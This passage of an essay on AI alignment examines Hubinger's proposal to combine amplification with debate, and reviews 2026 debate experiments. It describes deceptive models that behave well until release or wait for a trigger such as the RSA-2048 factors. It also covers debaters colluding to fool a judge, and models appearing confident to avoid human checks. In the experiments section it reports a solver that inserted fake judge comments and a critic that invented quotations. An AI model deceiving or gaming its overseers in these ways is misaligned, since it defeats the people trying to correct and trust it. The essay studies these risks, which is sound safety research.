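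The proofs for PSPACE and NEXP avoid this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems with short proofs that a fast program can check using random choices. They thought the same difficulty might seriously limit amplification. One bad step in HCH's huge tree of reasoning can be just as hard to find if it got there by accident, even though no opponent is trying to hide it.

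*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the game so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and defends that subclaim in the next round. A human judges only the final subclaim. Suppose one of the prover's ten subclaims is false and the prover doesn't know which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Most of the subclaims are true, so the prover will probably pick one whose estimate is off by only 0.1, and gain little.

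The main theorem shows that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and the argument is stable. It also shows that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average using comparable computing power, whether or not the argument is stable. Calling the computing power comparable assumes a small, fixed number of subclaims in each round. With q subclaims per round, the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is 10.

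An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subanswer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose an argument concludes that a drug works if most studies are favourable, and two-thirds of them are. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 99 essential steps, ρ is 99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this definition after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The protocol may reject a true claim if the only known argument for it is fragile, which is safer than accepting a false one but makes the system less useful.

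The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy can depend on the prover's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of problems. In its protocol, the second debater can win by showing that an argument is too fragile. Otherwise, the second debater chooses a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the conclusion. A false claim then loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and ρ = 4, that is at least one debate in 64, while checking the whole tree would mean examining 970,299 endpoints. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems if it can only ask for human judgements and can't use knowledge of how people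 reach them.

The synthesis has neither protection, because its arguments are free-form and it has no rule against fragile ones. A developer could take the reward from one of these newer games instead, but the guarantees would apply only if training ended with that reward rather than with imitation. Other requirements would remain. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that debate could solve outer alignment if developers also had good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies.

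Ending with imitation avoids relying on those guarantees, but it gives up part of debate's appeal. Hubinger wanted the reward to bring out arguments people wouldn't have thought of. Once only the imitation loss remains, M should keep such an argument only if HCH would have given it too.

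## What could go wrong during training, and what it would cost

Training on an objective that is safe at its optimum can still produce a dangerous model, because a model can score well for reasons the developer did not intend. In *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, Hubinger called the inner alignment of the combined procedure "quite questionable" and expected it to depend heavily on the available transparency tools.

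Deception is especially hard to catch. Suppose M, trained as a holiday adviser, has learned the goal of sending travellers to one airline. If M can tell that it is in training, it may give honest advice until its release, because bad advice would lead the developer to change M. Until then, its answers would look like those of a model whose goal was to help travellers.

### Describing dangers instead of constructing them

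Good behaviour in training is weaker evidence than one might hope. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that misbehaves at random, with a fixed but unknown probability. Suppose it behaves acceptably on m training questions and will face n similar questions after release. If the developer began by treating every probability of misbehaviour as equally likely, the chance of at least one unacceptable action after release is

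n/(m + n + 1).

This is about half when m and n are equal. To reduce it to 1%, the developer would need about 99 training questions for every question the model will face after release.

A deceptive model is worse, because it will look for signs that training is over. It might wait to misbehave until it sees a date later than any in its training data. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048. A developer who can't factor the number can't write a question that triggers this behavior, but someone may publish the factors one day.

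Relaxed adversarial training gets round this by letting the overseer describe a dangerous situation without constructing it. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" is enough. The overseer, Amp(M), estimates how likely each situation s is to come up after release and how likely M is to behave unacceptably in it. The penalty is then based on the worst case:

p ≈ the largest value of P(s) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given s).

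Suppose one input in 1,000 will contain the factors and M has an 80% chance of misbehaving on such an input. Then p is at least 0.0008. Multiplying by P(s) gives unlikely situations little weight, so the developer doesn't have to rule them out by hand.

Training lowers p along with the rest of the loss. Hubinger compares this with inspecting M only at intervals, by which time M may already be deceptive and hiding it. A penalty that applies throughout training could steer M away from deception before it develops.

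### An overseer built from M

For this to work, the overseer has to stay trustworthy even though it is built from M. A human who asks M whether M is safe will get a useless answer if M is already deceptive. Hubinger called this the recursion problem. His suggestions include keeping humans involved, at least early on, and using an older version of M that the developer already trusts. If the older version finds something wrong, it can run a binary search through the saved versions to find where the problem began. With 1,000 saved versions, this would take about ten checks, and the developer could then retrain from just before that point. The overseer only has to cope with the bad models that training could reach.

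Debate has a similar weakness. Kenton and colleagues note that it gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that two misaligned models could work together to fool the judge. The researchers plan to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to do this. The synthesis would need to start with such a model too, since M helps write both sides of the debate and judge them.

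The overseer must also be able to detect the problem. If Amp(M) treats any part of M that it can't understand as possibly dangerous, a bad model can't pass just because nobody has found anything wrong with it. But a good model must then be transparent enough to convince the overseer. Hubinger thought the most critical condition was that such a model exists, performs well and isn't too hard for training to find. He saw little chance for the approach if no transparency method makes this possible.

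Training on the overseer's estimate is also inherently risky. M can lower p by becoming safer, or by becoming a model that the overseer wrongly believes is safe. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained directly against a fixed AI judge learned to fool it in every setup they tried. The overseer in the synthesis isn't fixed, which may reduce this risk, but it improves only as fast as M's help does.

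### What the debaters could do about it

Debate rewards M for taking part in this oversight. The procedure stores a trace of how Amp(M) produced each argument, so the opponent can search the reasoning behind an argument as well as its wording. The developer wouldn't have to know in advance where to look. For example, the Alaska side would have a good chance of winning if it could show that M had picked its figures on Bali flights to favour one airline.

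M would first have to learn that it can win debates by inspecting the trace, and what to look for. Hubinger pointed out that this seems to require examples of someone catching a deceptive model, so the developer might have to create the kind of model the training is supposed to prevent.

Hubinger saw arguments for and against adding a reward to amplification. M's reward depends only on what the human does with its replies, so M has to learn to present information in a form the human can use. This could make M more transparent, and if winning debates takes the same skills as good oversight, Amp(M) would also become a better overseer. But training M to change what a human does could also teach it to trick the human. Both effects come from the same incentive, and which is stronger depends on how often the human notices a trick.

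### The dispute over myopia

The reward also makes it harder to keep M myopic. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, rather than for the output's consequences. A model that doesn't care what happens after its answer has no reason to deceive anyone for the sake of a later goal, and Hubinger hoped that overseers could check for myopia more easily than for deception itself. Myopia could also make answers more useful, because a non-myopic M might oversimplify its replies to make the human easier to predict.

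A debate reward encourages M to care about more than its current answer, because the reward comes at the end of the exchange. M's reply to an early subquestion earns the reward through its effect on everything that follows. A developer could settle for a model that cares only about the current debate, but Hubinger thought this might be much harder to verify than a model that cares only about its current answer.

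Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued that myopic training doesn't prevent a model from manipulating its supervisors. If a supervisor scores each answer by how well it is likely to work out, a model that optimizes only for its next score is still rewarded for answers with long-term effects. Hubinger replied that imitative amplification is a counterexample. The overseer may think about the long-term effects of its own actions, but training scores M's actions by how closely they match what the overseer would have done, not by their effects.

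To imitate someone who is pursuing a goal, M may have to copy some of that person's thinking. One commenter, still unsatisfied, asked why training would favour a model that thinks about how HCH would pursue the goal over one that simply pursues it, since both could give the same answers. Another reply was that Hubinger seemed to be describing a model that thinks myopically, which myopic training may not produce.

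This objection seems right. Imitation removes the reward for successful manipulation, but it doesn't determine M's goals, so the proposal needs an overseer who looks inside M. Hubinger's reply also covers only part of the synthesis, because training scores M's replies by their effects as long as the debate reward has any weight. Annealing the reward to zero ends this pressure but isn't guaranteed to remove a goal M has already learned.

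### Can a developer afford it?

Hubinger expected the combined reward and imitation loss to be more training competitive than either alone. The reward gives M information that a measure of textual distance misses, and could teach it to handle long tasks in which it is hard to tell which step led to success. The imitation loss gives M something to learn from between verdicts. The catastrophe penalty adds work because the overseer has to assess M throughout training, but it also makes M more likely to pass these assessments.

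The scarcest resource is human time. Hubinger notes that learning by self-play has worked well in games such as Go and StarCraft, but those games don't need a person to decide who won. A developer could train a model to predict human verdicts and use its predictions instead, but this would create new safety problems. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to become the norm, because an AI agent's attempt at one task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

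The synthesis is meant to save human time by letting M stand in for the human when M is confident. Some evidence suggests this can work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving only those sentences to people, about 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

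Accuracy rose again, to 91.3%, when the raters could see the evidence the AI had found but not its reasoning or verdict. When they also saw its verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. This suggests that M should give the human evidence more often than conclusions. But the benefit of the evidence disappeared as the raters gained practice. The scheme also depends on the AI being unsure when it is likely to be wrong, and a deceptive M could appear confident whenever that would keep the human from getting involved.

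Debate also makes training less efficient. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable. Only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, and the rest trained it to criticise. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought debate might need so much more human effort and computing power that only well-resourced groups could make it competitive. The speaker also asked how to reward a debate between two wrong answers so that the model still improves. Hubinger's synthesis has this problem too, because one side gets a reward of 1 even when both are wrong.

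All this effort is wasted if the skills disappear when the developer anneals the reward. A skill should last if it also helps M imitate Amp(M). For example, learning to check passport rules before recommending a destination would help with both debate and imitation, provided the human checks them too. Learning to find the objection that most impresses a judge might help only with winning debates. Hubinger hopes that skill at debate would carry over to imitation, but this is still a guess. To test it, a developer could train one model on imitation alone and another on the reward followed by imitation, using the same amount of computing power for each, and compare how well they imitate.

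### What happens when models train on debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted, so the gain in accuracy may have come mainly from the debaters supplying missing information. The 2026 experiments are more relevant because the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer.

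The strongest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, whose critic kept the accuracy of a Gemini model solving mathematics problems from falling as training continued. The judge was a smaller Gemini model that could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, which it didn't do when there was a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's assessments became shorter and more superficial.

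The critic behaved less well. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but attacking them brought more reward, and by late in training it rarely accepted a solution as correct. It pointed out real gaps, but it also quibbled over wording and used bold type and capital letters to impress the judge. In the early runs without a word limit, the solver's accuracy collapsed. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work, and the judge was easily swayed.

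Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest critic because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. A dishonest critic is a bigger problem in Hubinger's proposal because the imitation loss also trains M to reproduce what Amp(M) writes when attacking an answer, and Amp(M) relies on M when it judges.

Two of their smaller experiments bear on Hubinger's design. In one, a critic rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so, but a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. The judge may have been limiting the critic's progress, which is a reason to want a judge that improves along with the debaters. In the other, there was no critic, and the judge chose the better of two separate solutions. The solver learned to fool the judge even faster than before. Hubinger's final question, whether the even or odd arguments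 helped more, also calls for a comparison, so any benefit would have to come from the two sides answering each other.

Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers, and found that debate training overrode the instruction and brought accuracy back to about its usual peak. This is encouraging, but they call the test relatively mild, and an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model has reason to hide.

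Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment with less favourable results. It also used mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. One difference is that the model in this experiment could already solve most of the problems before training.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic did no better than no critic. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result with a method that needs less compute and imitates training by selecting from many samples. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model judged them. On programming questions, picking the solutions the judge rated highest made accuracy worse. Adding a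 critic fixed this, but picking the strongest critiques made no measurable difference.

These results may be compatible. Without a critic, Kenton's solver learned a trick that works on every question. Selecting from ready-made solutions can't teach a model such a trick, a limit Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. An untrained critic might be good enough against ordinary mistakes but fail once the solver has adapted to it. In the synthesis, M plays both sides, so the critic would be trained anyway.

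All of these experiments use a separate AI judge that doesn't change, and the debaters write without human help. Hubinger's judge includes a human and changes with M. This might make the judge harder to fool, but an error M has learned could also affect the argument, the reply and the verdict at once.

### Do people and models judge better after a debate?

Elasky and colleagues' tests give some idea of what a good verdict requires. They compared debate with a single model defending its answer unopposed, and debate helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, adding a critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer and hardly changed how often it rejected a right one. For training, reducing wrong acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for bad reasoning. In the other two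 pairs, the judge checked the work much less often when there was a critic.

In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain capability level. A poor M could therefore make the verdicts worse if the developer substitutes it for the human too early.

People seem to benefit more from debate than weaker AI models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single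 model argued for one side, accuracy didn't improve.

That is a real gain, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If those verdicts set the debate reward, the correct side would receive an average of 0.576 − 0.424, or about 0.15, per debate, compared with 1 from a perfect judge. Training can still work with a noisy reward if the errors are random, but this is much less likely if the judges keep making the same mistakes, because M can learn to exploit them. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test gives p = 1.0, so this is no evidence of a real effect.

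AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. Combining several people's weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no such method significantly helped the AI judges. When similar judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. This is a reason for caution about a human consulting many copies of one model, though that human decides alone, without having to reach agreement with them.

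The human judges in this study had no assistant, and nobody trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts. The study therefore tests something close to Amp(M) at the start of training, when M is no help. None of the 2026 debate experiments tests the combined procedure, because none trains a model to imitate a human who can consult it. There is also little evidence for amplification on its own. Jain and colleagues list iterated amplification among the methods that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks.
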